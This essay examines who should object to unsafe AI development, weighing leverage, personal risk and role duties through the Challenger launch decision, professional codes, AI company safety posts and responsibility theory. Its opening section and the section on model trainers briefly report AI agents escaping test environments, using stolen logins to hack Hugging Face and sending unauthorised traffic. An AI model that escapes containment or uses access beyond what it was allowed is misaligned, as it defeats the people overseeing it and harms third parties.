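# Who should bear the burden of objecting to unsafe AI development: leverage, personal risk and role

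## Who can object inside AI development, and how

When an AI company does something unsafe, many people inside and outside it could object. They differ in how much they could change and how much they would lose by speaking. The ethics of dissent in AI development concerns which of them have a duty to object, and how much that duty can require them to give up.

Suppose a company has planned three weeks of safety tests for a new model, partly to find out whether it will help users break into computer systems, but management stops the tests after one week because a competitor has announced a release. Who should object? A research director could still hold the model back by refusing to approve it. A safety engineer who ran the tests knows which ones are missing, but his visa depends on his job, so he may have to leave the country if the company fires him. A university professor who hears about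 this from a former student could publish a criticism without fear for her salary. A voter who reads the criticism could write to his representative or join a protest.

One proposal places the duty to object most heavily on the people with the most leverage and the least personal risk. Leverage is how much a person's or group's objection raises the chance that a decision changes. Personal risk is the objector's expected loss, in income, shares, career, legal status, friendships or safety. The main alternative assigns the duty by role, so whoever tests or approves models must object when the tests are inadequate. The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the engineer, because testing is his job but he also has the most to lose.

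Events in 2026 made the question practical. In July OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* described escapes from internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and nationwide protests against data centers in the same month. Calls for a slowdown used to come from sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centers, but they now come increasingly from co-founders and chief scientists, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Senior executives were among the more than 1,200 AI company employees who signed the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #81*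 (2026) reported that public attention to AI risk surged in September after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. The researchers blamed their stand on safety, while the company cited its rules on sensitive information.

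### Forms of dissent

A standard definition of principled organizational dissent, from a 1986 essay by the management scholar Jill Graham, is an effort by individuals in the workplace to protest or change the status quo because they object in conscience to a policy or practice. The appeal to conscience separates such dissent from a dispute over pay or promotion. The definition also covers failed attempts, since it requires only an effort. But it applies only to people in the workplace, which leaves out professors and voters. To include them, dissent has to mean any effort to protest or change a practice that one thinks is wrong.

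Each of the six forms of dissent below is open to at least some of the people in the example. They are listed roughly in order of personal risk and publicity.

Objecting internally usually carries the least personal risk and reaches the fewest people. An engineer might tell his manager, or whoever approves releases, that two weeks of tests are missing. This is much more likely to achieve something if someone has to answer him. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a dissent channel for technical staff on a hypothetical AI project under direct US government control. The channel would have to resolve concerns as well as record them, and a surrogate would represent the dissenter, who could then remain anonymous. That would matter most in a small team, where a manager can easily guess who wrote an unsigned complaint.

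An employee can also refuse a task. For example, an engineer might stay in his job but refuse to sign a report that describes the tests as complete. Managers will find this harder to overlook than a memo, because they must either get someone else to sign or delay the release.

A collective letter spreads the objection over many names and can go to management, a government or the public. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public letter, six of them anonymously, as The Hill reported. They asked AI companies not to make agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to support a culture of open criticism. A letter may not reach the person who decides. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders recalls a 1945 petition to President Truman from the physicist Leo Szilárd and other Manhattan Project scientists,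 who wanted the United States to tell Japan the terms of surrender before using the atomic bomb. The petition never reached Truman, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, looked for evidence of unlawful behaviour by Szilárd.

A report to a regulator takes the matter to an outsider with legal power, often in confidence. It is a form of whistleblowing, in which a present or former member of an organisation discloses its wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. The law may protect a whistleblower only if the danger meets a certain standard. One American standard requires a "substantial and specific danger", and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests widening it to also cover a reasonable belief that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. The change would matter to the safety engineer, who cannot point to a specific danger because the tests that might have revealed one never took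 place.

An objector can disclose the facts publicly by giving them to a journalist or posting them under their own name. Public disclosure can't be undone and may breach a contract. The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

Employees can also object by resigning, which ends their salary and access, and sometimes their claim to shares. They can leave quietly or criticize the company publicly. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 with a pledge of 20% of its computing power. When he left in May 2024, he wrote publicly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in The Next Web).

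This order is only approximate. A quiet resignation attracts less notice than an open letter, and a person with savings and other job offers may find it easier to leave than to spend a year arguing with colleagues. For an engineer on a visa, though, resigning may be the riskiest step.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman offered a simpler division in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970). People who are dissatisfied with a group can leave it (exit), or they can say what should change and try to persuade its members or leaders (voice). Tufts University's short teaching summary, also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, says that people who exit no longer share in what the group does, and that their departure can signal a dissatisfaction that leads the group to change. It describes voice as often more difficult and stressful, and treats being unable to use either option as a sign of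 oppression.

Internal objections, letters, reports and disclosures are all forms of voice, while resignation is exit. Resigning with a public statement combines the two. Refusing a task lies somewhere between them, since the engineer withdraws from that task but stays in the company. Professors and voters are outside the company, so they have only voice, apart from cancelling a subscription or turning down a research contract.

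Saunders used both in turn. He worked at OpenAI for three years, including when the company discussed its Preparedness Framework, a scheme for measuring and responding to its models' risks. The first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it had rated "Critical", the most severe level. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment to release no system rated "High" or "Critical" unless the company first reduced the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, and Saunders credits it for that. He remained uneasy that the chief executive would be the main judge of whether a system had become safe enough, with an advisory group that could be overruled. He also put other ideas to people in power and felt ignored.

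When Saunders resigned from OpenAI, he meant to go mostly quietly to avoid causing trouble for those who stayed. He changed his mind over the exit agreements, under which departing employees stood to lose vested equity worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these terms after they became public and it came under pressure from inside and outside. This is the account of one participant who had lost trust in his employer, so it is better evidence for the order of events than for the motives of OpenAI's leaders. It also shows that resignations can leave an organisation with fewer people to object next time. According to Saunders, many and perhaps all of the people who spoke up in that discussion have since left.

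### Four senses of "responsible"

Asking who should object means asking who is responsible, and "responsible" has several meanings. In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished them with a story about a sea captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety. He was also responsible for the loss of the ship, though he held the winter storms responsible. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane, and the courts held him responsible for negligence. Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* explains the four senses Hart drew from the story, each of which has a counterpart in AI development.

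- Role responsibility covers the duties that a person has by virtue of a role, such as mother, doctor or captain. The head of testing at an AI company has a role responsibility to see that the planned tests take place.
- Causal responsibility belongs to whatever brought an event about, and things and events can have it as well as persons. OpenAI's agents were causally responsible for the intrusion at Hugging Face, whether or not it makes sense to blame software.
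- Liability responsibility falls on whoever has to pay damages, make compensation or explain what happened. Under a rule of strict liability, an AI company would have to compensate people whom a defect in its model had harmed, even if it had done everything possible to make the model safe.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to reason and to understand and control one's own behaviour. An engineer who approves a test report after two nights without sleep has less of this ability than usual.

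Blame depends on several of these. According to Johnson, a person is typically blameworthy when she could understand and control what she did, she did something she was not supposed to do, such as neglecting a duty of her role, and her act or omission caused the harm. Suppose the company releases its half-tested model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The research director meets all three conditions if she understood and controlled her decision to approve the release, her job required her to insist on the tests, and the missing tests would have exposed the problem. The voter had no such duty and contributed almost nothing to the attack, so it would be strange to blame him for it.

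Before the release, however, there is no harm to blame anyone for, and the four people need to know what they ought to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* distinguishes retrospective responsibility, which concerns praise and blame for past actions, from prospective responsibility, which concerns the duties a person has now. The two are connected, because people who neglect their duties usually get the blame when things go wrong. For example, others hold a ship's captain responsible for a wreck because he has a duty to keep the ship safe.

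People who disagree about duties will therefore also disagree about blame. The professor's silence about the shortened tests is a fault if she has a duty to speak, and otherwise only a missed chance to do some good. Much of the dispute over who should object to unsafe AI development is a disagreement about duties, which people can have even when they agree on every fact about the release.

A person can also have a duty without being at fault. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a customer who slips in a shop and breaks a vase. Most people think he owes the owner something, even though he could not help it. The useful term in the debate about dissent is forward-looking responsibility, a duty to help put something right whether or not one is to blame. The professor did not shorten the tests, but she may still have a forward-looking responsibility to help.

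Some philosophers treat all talk of responsibility as a social practice that pressures people to behave well. On that view, one could assign the duty to object wherever doing so would do the most good. Johnson notes a drawback, which is that this account drops the idea that people are answerable for their own actions, and many consider that idea central to responsibility.

### The people who could object

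Senior staff are executives, founders, chief scientists and team leaders with authority over research, release or budgets. The research director in the example belongs to this group, as did Leike at OpenAI. A founder with a large shareholding and the leader of a ten-person team may have little in common besides this authority.

Other employees do the work without that authority, but they often know more about a particular danger than the people above them. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the technical teams who work directly with models to learn of new risks first, and would therefore let technical staff, as well as leaders, start an emergency pause. But Johnson points out that modern technologies are too complex for any one contributor to understand fully, and that when engineers divide up a project, a problem can end up in no one's part. A safety engineer who knows which tests are missing may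 not know whether another team has checked for the same problems, or what the director has promised the board.

A well-funded researcher is someone whose income, because of tenure, grants or private wealth, does not depend on the company they criticise. A tenured professor qualifies if the company does not fund her laboratory. A former employee who has sold his shares and can live on the proceeds also qualifies, and he may know the company far better than the professor does.

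The last group is citizens of host countries, a phrase with two meanings. A host country is home to a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models, and its laws govern that company. The main examples are the United States, China and the United Kingdom. In one sense, the citizens are the public, who can protest, petition and, where elections are free, vote. The voter in the example is one of them, and so were many of the demonstrators against data centers in July 2026.

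In the other sense, citizens are employees who hold citizenship of the country where they work. If the safety engineer were a citizen, the company could still dismiss him, and he could still lose his shares and his friends at work, but the state could not deport him for being unemployed. He may also have seen the tests stop, while a voter will normally hear of it only after somebody else has objected.

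## Duties that come with a job or a profession

If the duty to object to unsafe AI development depends on a person's role, it falls on the safety engineer who runs the tests and the research director who approves the release before it falls on a professor or a voter.

### How a role creates a duty

The philosopher Michael Hardimon's article "Role Obligations" (1994) gives an influential account of these duties. As Simmons reports it, a role obligation is a moral requirement that belongs to an institutional role, such as bus driver, sister or citizen, and gets both its content and its force from that role. The role's function determines the content. This matters because job descriptions are rarely complete. The engineer's contract may not mention cancelled tests, but the purpose of testing is to ensure that whoever approves the release knows what the model can do, and he defeats that purpose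 if he keeps quiet about the cancellation.

A role can bind someone because they accepted it. On what Hardimon calls the standard view, people acquire a job's obligations by accepting the job, and it is doubtful that unchosen roles, such as sister, carry obligations. Hardimon defends the obligations of unchosen roles too. The disagreement matters little for the engineer and the director, who both accepted their jobs, but it matters for the voter, who was probably born a citizen.

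Accepting a job is a weak basis for duty if someone took it mainly to get a visa. Sciaraffa adds that people who identify with a role find meaning and self-determination in doing what it requires, and argues that this, together with fairness to others who do their part, gives them a moral duty to do it. Some AI safety staff clearly identify with their work. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's mission had been central to their lives. But if identification were the only basis for duty, a cynical colleague in the same job would have a weaker duty than they did. *All Together Now* avoids this problem by arguing that merely occupying a socially recognised role creates moral duties, though stronger reasons can override them.

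A second ground for the duty is that other people rely on whoever holds the job. Once a company appoints someone to test its models, others stop checking for themselves. The director reads a summary instead of the raw results, and customers assume that somebody has looked. If the tester then stays silent about a problem, the director and customers may be worse off than if the company had never had a tester.

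The third ground is special knowledge. Korbak and his co-authors wrote that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Outsiders can't object to a danger they have never heard of. But knowledge mainly supports a duty to tell others, and someone without a relevant post can acquire it by accident.

### What the professional codes require

Professional codes set out some of these duties. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), revised in 2018, obliges computing professionals to report signs of system risks that might result in harm. Under the code, whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do not act. Professionals should assess the situation before reporting, however, because careless reports can also do harm. The ACM can expel members who break the code, but people can work in computing without being members.

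Members of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) agree to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first, and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. They also agree not to retaliate against people who report violations. The IEEE's strongest penalty is expulsion.

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body, has the most definite rule for engineers who are overruled. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". The society can discipline only its members, but state licensing boards often have similar rules and can take away an engineer's licence. That threat is serious for someone who signs off bridges, but many engineers in manufacturing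 are exempt from licensing, and nobody needs a licence to train an AI model.

The safety engineer would therefore have a clear professional duty to report the missing tests inside the company. He may also have to report them outside the company under the ACM's code of ethics, and the NSPE's code requires him to do so once managers have overruled him and lives are at stake.

### The Challenger launch decision

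The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and cold made the rubber hard and slow to seal. The evening before the launch, Thiokol and NASA discussed a forecast of 26°F (−3°C) in a long telephone conference. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reproduces much of the testimony about that evening. Three Thiokol employees in quite different positions took part in the conference.

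Roger Boisjoly was an engineer whose job was to assess the seals. GlobalSpec recounts that in 1985 he warned that the seal problem could destroy a shuttle and its launch pad. Thiokol responded with a task force, which he later said lacked resources and management support. On the call, he argued that cold would slow the seals down. The coldest launch until then, at 53°F (12°C), had left jet-black grease between the rings. Asked to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone also pointed out that gas had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, so temperature could not be the whole explanation.

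Allan McDonald was Thiokol's senior representative to NASA at the launch site. He had learned of the forecast that afternoon, passed detailed temperatures to the engineers, and asked that the vice president for engineering take part, because he wanted engineers rather than programme managers to make the decision.

That vice president was Robert Lund, who was both an engineer and a manager. He presented the engineers' conclusion that NASA should not launch below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering official, replied that he was appalled but would not recommend a launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty.

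During the break Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, using photographs and a sketch, until they saw nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said a management decision was necessary. He told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers then agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it.

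Lund had no new data on how the seals behaved at 26°F. Mason recalled one point that had not come across earlier: rings had still sealed in tests after engineers cut large pieces out of them. But when the commission's chairman asked Lund why he had changed his mind when he changed hats, Lund talked about the burden of proof. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening the managers found themselves trying to prove that the motor would not work, and they could not.

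Changing the question was enough to reverse the answer. Given the same lack of proof, an engineer who asks whether there is evidence that the seals are safe at 26°F will advise against flying, while a manager who asks whether anyone can prove that they will fail will let the launch go ahead. This is one case, and Lund was explaining himself after seven deaths. The case also can't separate the effect of his role from that of NASA's pressure, so experiments on role expectations are useful too.

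McDonald went on arguing with NASA during the break. He said he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the conditions for which the motor was qualified. By his later account, he also refused to sign the launch recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's manager for the boosters, testified that he knew of no request for McDonald to sign, and that one would have been unusual because another Thiokol manager, Joseph Kilminster, signed all such documents. Just before the break, McDonald had asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that a second ring might seal the joint, which Hardy mistook for support for launching.

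When the call resumed, Kilminster read out the new recommendation. According to Hardy, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that no one had polled him. He told the commission that he had had his say, and he accepted that managers had a right to weigh an engineer's input and then decide.

The NSPE's rule would have required more of him, whether or not it bound him. NASA's top decision-makers did not know that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts. One sentence from Boisjoly or Thompson on the open line might have mattered more than another half hour of arguing with Mason. But both men had just failed to persuade their own managers, and neither could know what the people above Mulloy had heard.

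All three testified. Colleagues and managers then shunned Boisjoly. He left Thiokol, became ill and later lectured on engineering ethics. Thiokol took away McDonald's responsibilities but restored them after members of Congress protested. He then led the redesign of the booster joints. The company moved Lund to other work.

### The problem of many hands

It is hard to say who decided to launch. Hardy relied on Thiokol's recommendation, which Thiokol's managers had changed after hearing NASA's objections. Stanley Reinartz, NASA's shuttle project manager at the Marshall Space Flight Center, confirmed that he chose not to take the matter to the next level up. Mulloy thought the problem belonged at his own level and had been resolved there. William Lucas, who directed the Marshall center, heard early in the morning that a concern had been raised and settled. He did not pass this on because he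 was not in that reporting line, but he testified that he would have objected if he had known how many engineers opposed the flight.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials. When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for it. Thompson rejected two common solutions. Putting all the responsibility on the person at the top is unfair if that person knew nothing about the dispute, as was the case with the head of NASA's shuttle programme. Spreading it over the whole organisation would hold Boisjoly and Mason equally responsible.

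He proposed to judge people individually. Someone is responsible if their act or omission helped to bring about the outcome, unless they acted under compulsion or did not know something they could not reasonably have been expected to know. It is no excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. On this test Reinartz bears considerable responsibility, since he knew of the concern and chose not to escalate it, while Boisjoly bears much less.

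This works better for assigning blame than for preventing accidents. In some failures, everyone may have made a small and understandable mistake. So in a later essay, "Designing Responsibility", Thompson argued for giving particular people the task of finding and correcting faults in the organisation before they cause harm. Somebody would then have the job of noticing that a dispute over seals could end two levels below the people who approve launches.

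In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal for AI. They want a named person to be responsible for each consequential decision, including earlier ones that make a release hard to stop, such as which evaluations to run. A record would show who challenged the decision beforehand and whether anyone overrode a warning. The named person could become a scapegoat. Rosenbacke and colleagues answer that a review should judge the quality of the decision and the institution around it, so that a reasonable decision with a bad outcome remains defensible.

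### Safety posts at AI companies

AI companies have begun to write down who must assess a danger and who may stop work because of it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out the duties of a Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* establishes a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. In September 2026 the company added guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk, and says that rigorous safety cases are still an aspiration. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Chinese financial journalist 卜, lists the positions involved.

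| Post | Written duty | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve relevant development and deployment decisions; deal with reports that the company has broken its policy | Yes, shared with the chief executive |
| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Approve a risk report if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the risks that competitors already create | Yes, in those cases |
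| Anthropic's experts who draft risk reports | Assess the risks of its models | No |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend safeguards | No, company leaders can reject its advice |
| Author of an OpenAI dissent report | Look for holes in a safety case and estimate the risk independently | No, but the training team must respond |
| OpenAI's senior reviewers (a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist) | Review the safety case before training starts or continues | Yes, each of them alone |

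People who write system cards, the reports that companies publish about a new model's abilities and tests, are in much the same position as Anthropic's drafters. They can refuse to describe the tests as complete, but somebody else decides whether to release the model.

Thiokol's engineers could advise against launching Challenger but could not veto it. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argued that requiring several groups to sign off would therefore have prevented the launch. But Thiokol as a company had something close to a veto, since Hardy would not recommend launching against its advice, and its managers gave that up in half an hour. A research vice president at OpenAI is in a position rather like Lund's, responsible both for stopping a dangerous training run and for getting good models out of it.

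The dissent report may therefore be the more useful safeguard. Its author has to look for reasons the run is unsafe, and the team has to answer them. This puts the burden of proof back on the team, as Thiokol's engineers expected. But the author still works for the company, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would require a challenger whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through.

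At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the procedure has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them. Ordinary staff can report breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and can report to someone other than the officer. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk reports, so many people could notice if the public version left out something important.

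### A model trainer without a safety title

Most people who build AI models hold none of these posts. Someone who runs reinforcement learning jobs might notice an agent sending traffic to an address it should not be able to reach. Something like this happened at OpenAI, where, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

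Acceptance gives this trainer only a weak duty, because she signed on to produce capable models. Reliance gives her a stronger one, because the monitoring team can't investigate an anomaly that nobody mentions. Special knowledge gives her the strongest, because she may be the only person who has looked at that log. The ACM's duty to report signs of risk applies to computing professionals whatever their title.

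So she has a duty to report the traffic, and to keep asking if nobody replies. She does not have to establish what it means, which may take access she lacks. She also does not have to stop the whole run on her own authority, unless the company gives her that power. Toyota gave its assembly workers this kind of power by letting any of them pull a cord to halt the line without punishment. If a company let its trainers halt a run in the same way, failing to do so would be much harder to excuse.

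Robert Ebeling's actions before the Challenger launch are another example of this kind of duty. He managed the ignition system and final assembly, not the seals, but he called the engineers together when he heard the weather forecast. According to Create Digital, he told his wife that night that Challenger was going to blow up. He did not have the authority to stop the launch, but the telephone conference might never have happened without him.

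### If the employer writes the role

The most serious objection to role-based duties is that the employer usually writes the role and can rewrite it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise, though it still promises to delay in some cases, for instance if it has a clear lead. Its reason, that a lone pause might leave the field to less careful developers, may be a good one. But the change turned a rule that the Responsible Scaling Officer could have invoked against the company into a matter of judgement.

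A reorganisation can make a duty less clear even when no policy changes. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its team assessing catastrophic risks, but the company said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An employer can also leave the limits of a role unclear. Korbak and his co-authors maintain that they contacted outside organisations within the mandates of their jobs, and that policies were still developing at the time. This is one side of the dispute, and OpenAI disagreed about what its rules allowed. But if staff can't tell which conversations their job permits, some will stop having them.

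One reply from professional ethics is that an employer does not define the whole role. A hospital can tell a surgeon when to operate, but operating without sterilisation would be bad surgery even if the hospital ordered it. Similarly, someone who signs a safety assessment owes its readers honesty, even if a manager has removed that requirement from the job description. Hardimon's definition supports this because it ties the duty to the role's function. Collins's *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* discusses roles whose demands seem to conflict with morality, such as that of a financial adviser who must put clients into risky investments to pass probation. The chapter's title suggests that a role can also include a duty to change what the role demands.

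This reply is weaker in AI than in medicine. A surgeon who refuses an improper order can point to a licensing board and to standards that every hospital shares. An AI safety engineer has professional codes but no licence that depends on following them, and the field has not yet agreed on what counts as an adequate test. A company could also close its testing team, leaving nobody whose job is to object.

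Natural duties fill part of this gap. People owe these duties to others simply as persons, and they include not harming others and helping them when it takes little sacrifice. Moreau notes in *Morality and Role Obligations* that contemporary moral theory usually treats such duties as the whole of morality. Natural duties don't come from the employer, so the employer can't cancel them. Suppose the engineer learns that the half-tested model can shut down hospital computers. Even if his manager took him off testing that afternoon, he would still have a reason to warn someone, because he owes that duty to the patients, who never agreed to the reorganisation.

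A separate difficulty is that a danger may fall between two roles, even if every job description is honest. At NASA, one group of engineers had been testing the joints and growing more worried throughout 1985, but its reporting line did not include the managers above Mulloy's level. Thompson proposes making somebody responsible for finding such gaps, and the codes help by stating duties to the public that extend beyond one's own task. Neither will catch everything, particularly in companies that reorganise as often as AI companies do.

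When no one's job or profession makes them responsible for a problem, the natural duty to warn may be the only duty left, and it gives little guidance about who should speak. If fifty engineers see the same alert and none of them is responsible for handling it, all fifty have the same duty to speak, and each can reasonably assume that someone else already has.

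## Who can change a decision, and why that creates responsibility

One way to choose among the fifty engineers who saw the alert is to ask which of them could get something done about it. One engineer may know the research director well, or be the only person who understands the log. On this view, she has a stronger duty to speak than the other forty-nine, even though she did no more than they to cause the problem.

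### Why the ability to help can create a duty

A passer-by who can swim ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond if he can do it safely, no matter who let the child fall in, but one who can't swim has no duty to jump in. The duty therefore comes partly from the ability to help, and it doesn't depend on who was at fault.

Wood (2012), in *The Case for Leverage-Based Corporate Human Rights Responsibility*, extends this idea to companies that could stop other people's abuses. He finds the ordinary duty of rescue too narrow for the purpose, because it covers only emergencies, and also too broad, because it binds any stranger who happens to be nearby. So he adds a requirement of connection and relaxes the others. A company has a responsibility to use its leverage when it meets four conditions:

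1. It has a morally significant connection to the people whose rights are at risk or to whoever is threatening them. This can be a relationship with those people, or the threatened interest may have something to do with the company's activities, products or services.
2. It can make an appreciable contribution to improving the situation, alone or with others, by influencing those it deals with.
3. It can do so at a modest cost, relative to its resources and the strength of its connection.
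4. The threat to human rights is substantial.

The responsibility grows with a person's connection, their leverage and the seriousness of the threat, and shrinks the more they would lose by objecting. They are responsible for making a reasonable effort, since nobody can promise to change what someone else does.

Wood was arguing against John Ruggie, the United Nations special representative on business and human rights, who had rejected leverage as a basis for responsibility because "can" does not imply "ought". Wood agrees that leverage alone is not enough, so a rich Canadian company with no dealings in Cambodia does not have to help Cambodian children just because it could. But he notes that under Ruggie's own 2011 Guiding Principles, companies should try to prevent harms directly linked to their business relationships, even harms they did not contribute to. Wood reads this as a modest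 version of his own view.

A company can spread a loss over thousands of shareholders, while an engineer who loses his visa bears most of the loss himself. Apart from that important difference, Wood's argument about companies also applies to employees, because Wood based it on the duties of individuals. In the example of the shortened tests, the research director has an obvious connection to the release and can hold it back. The professor's connection is weaker, but she taught the person who told her about the tests, and if she works on AI, the danger concerns her own field. A tenured historian who heard the same story at dinner would have less of a duty.

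Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, denies that people must be connected to a harm to be responsible for reducing it. He imagines scientists who live entirely cut off from the world economy and have found a cheap way to reduce harm in the clothing industry. He argues that they should share it, even though they have no connection to the industry. The dispute makes little difference to the historian, since few people would listen to her about AI testing. It matters more for someone like a billionaire who has never invested in AI but can influence a president.

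### Young's four parameters

In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young based responsibility on participation instead of rescue. She argued that everyone whose actions contribute to the structural processes behind an injustice shares a responsibility to remedy it, and can meet it only by acting with others. Her main example was sweatshop clothing. Factory owners say they can't pay more because competitors would undercut them, and the brands that place the orders are under pressure too.

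The AI company in the example is in a similar position. Its managers stopped the tests because a competitor had announced a release, and the competitor's managers may have cut their own tests for the same reason. A manager still made the decision and can be blamed for it, and Young did not want to abolish blame. But replacing that manager would not change the competition between the companies.

Because almost everyone takes part in many unjust processes, Young proposed four parameters to help people decide what to do first, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice*.

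*Power* is the capacity to change the process. People should focus on the areas where they have the most power, which may mean pressing a few key players who can influence the rest. In AI, these would include the people who approve releases.

*Privilege* is a favourable position within the structure, which makes it easier to bear losses. A middle-class shopper can switch to more expensive clothes more easily than someone on the minimum wage. An employee who has already sold his shares can criticise the company more easily than one who is waiting for them to vest. This parameter concerns personal risk more than leverage.

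*Interest* gives responsibility to the people who stand to gain from change, including the victims. Young thought that garment workers should speak out about their conditions where they can do so without extraordinary sacrifice, partly because they know those conditions best. This argument works less well for AI. The patients whose hospital might lose its computers have a strong interest in the tests being run, but they don't know that anyone cancelled them.

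*Collective ability* belongs to people who can draw on an existing organisation, such as a union, a student association or a group of shareholders. An engineer in a union already has a way to reach colleagues, which an equally worried engineer without a union would have to build.

Gunnemyr points out a tension in Young's theory. All four parameters concern what people are able to do, so how someone should act depends largely on their capacity, but whether they are responsible does not. He sees no good reason for this difference. If he is right, Young's theory is closer to Wood's than it looks, and both support assigning more of the duty to people with more leverage.

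### What leverage consists of

Neither philosopher explains how to assess an individual employee's leverage. It helps to divide leverage into five parts and assess each one separately.

| Part of leverage | What to ask | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Can this person approve, delay or veto the decision? | The director can refuse to approve the release |
| Difficulty of replacement | How long would the work stop if this person refused or left? | The engineer may be the only one who can run the tests before the release date |
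| Private information | What does this person know that the decision-maker or the public does not? | The engineer knows which tests are missing |
| Credibility with outsiders | Would a regulator or journalist believe this person? | The professor is an expert and has no stake in the company |
| Ability to bring others along | Who would join if this person objected first? | The director's team might follow her |

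Someone can have a lot of one part and little leverage overall. The engineer's knowledge of what the tests missed is useless if nobody with authority will listen, and the director can't use her authority to fix the problem unless someone tells her about it. Before the Challenger launch, Boisjoly had the information about the seals, but Lund had the vote. An objection often works by combining the parts, for example when an engineer explains the gap in the tests to a professor whom journalists trust.

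The parts also change at different speeds. Private information loses its value to the holder as soon as he shares it, though others can then use it. Scarce skills are worth most just before a deadline, when a company has no time to hire a replacement. Credibility grows slowly, but one careless accusation can destroy it.

Formal authority counts only if it covers the decision in question. Collins's TechRadar report *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) describes a Google director who had resigned by June 2026 over the company's military AI contracts. The director's position did not include a veto over Pentagon contracts. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also lacked the authority he needed, so he appealed to someone more senior. His *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) describes taking his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writing a framework of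 limits and oversight for government contracts. By his account, nobody evaluated the framework, and Google signed a contract.

### One more objector and the whole group

If P(n) is the chance that a decision changes when n people object, then the nth objector's leverage is P(n) − P(n − 1). This can be very different from the leverage of the whole group, which is P(n) − P(0).

Suppose ten engineers are preparing the release, and the company needs at least seven of them to finish it, so four refusals will stop it. If only one engineer refuses, the release goes ahead. If three have already refused, one more refusal stops it. If six refuse, each of them can truthfully say that the release would have stopped without her refusal, even though together they stopped it.

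An engineer who has to choose without knowing what the others will do can only estimate the chance that his refusal will be decisive. If he thinks the ten possible numbers of refusals among his nine colleagues, from zero to nine, are equally likely, there is a 10% chance that exactly three of them will refuse and his own refusal will decide the matter. That is far from zero, but four engineers who agreed to refuse together would be certain to decide it.

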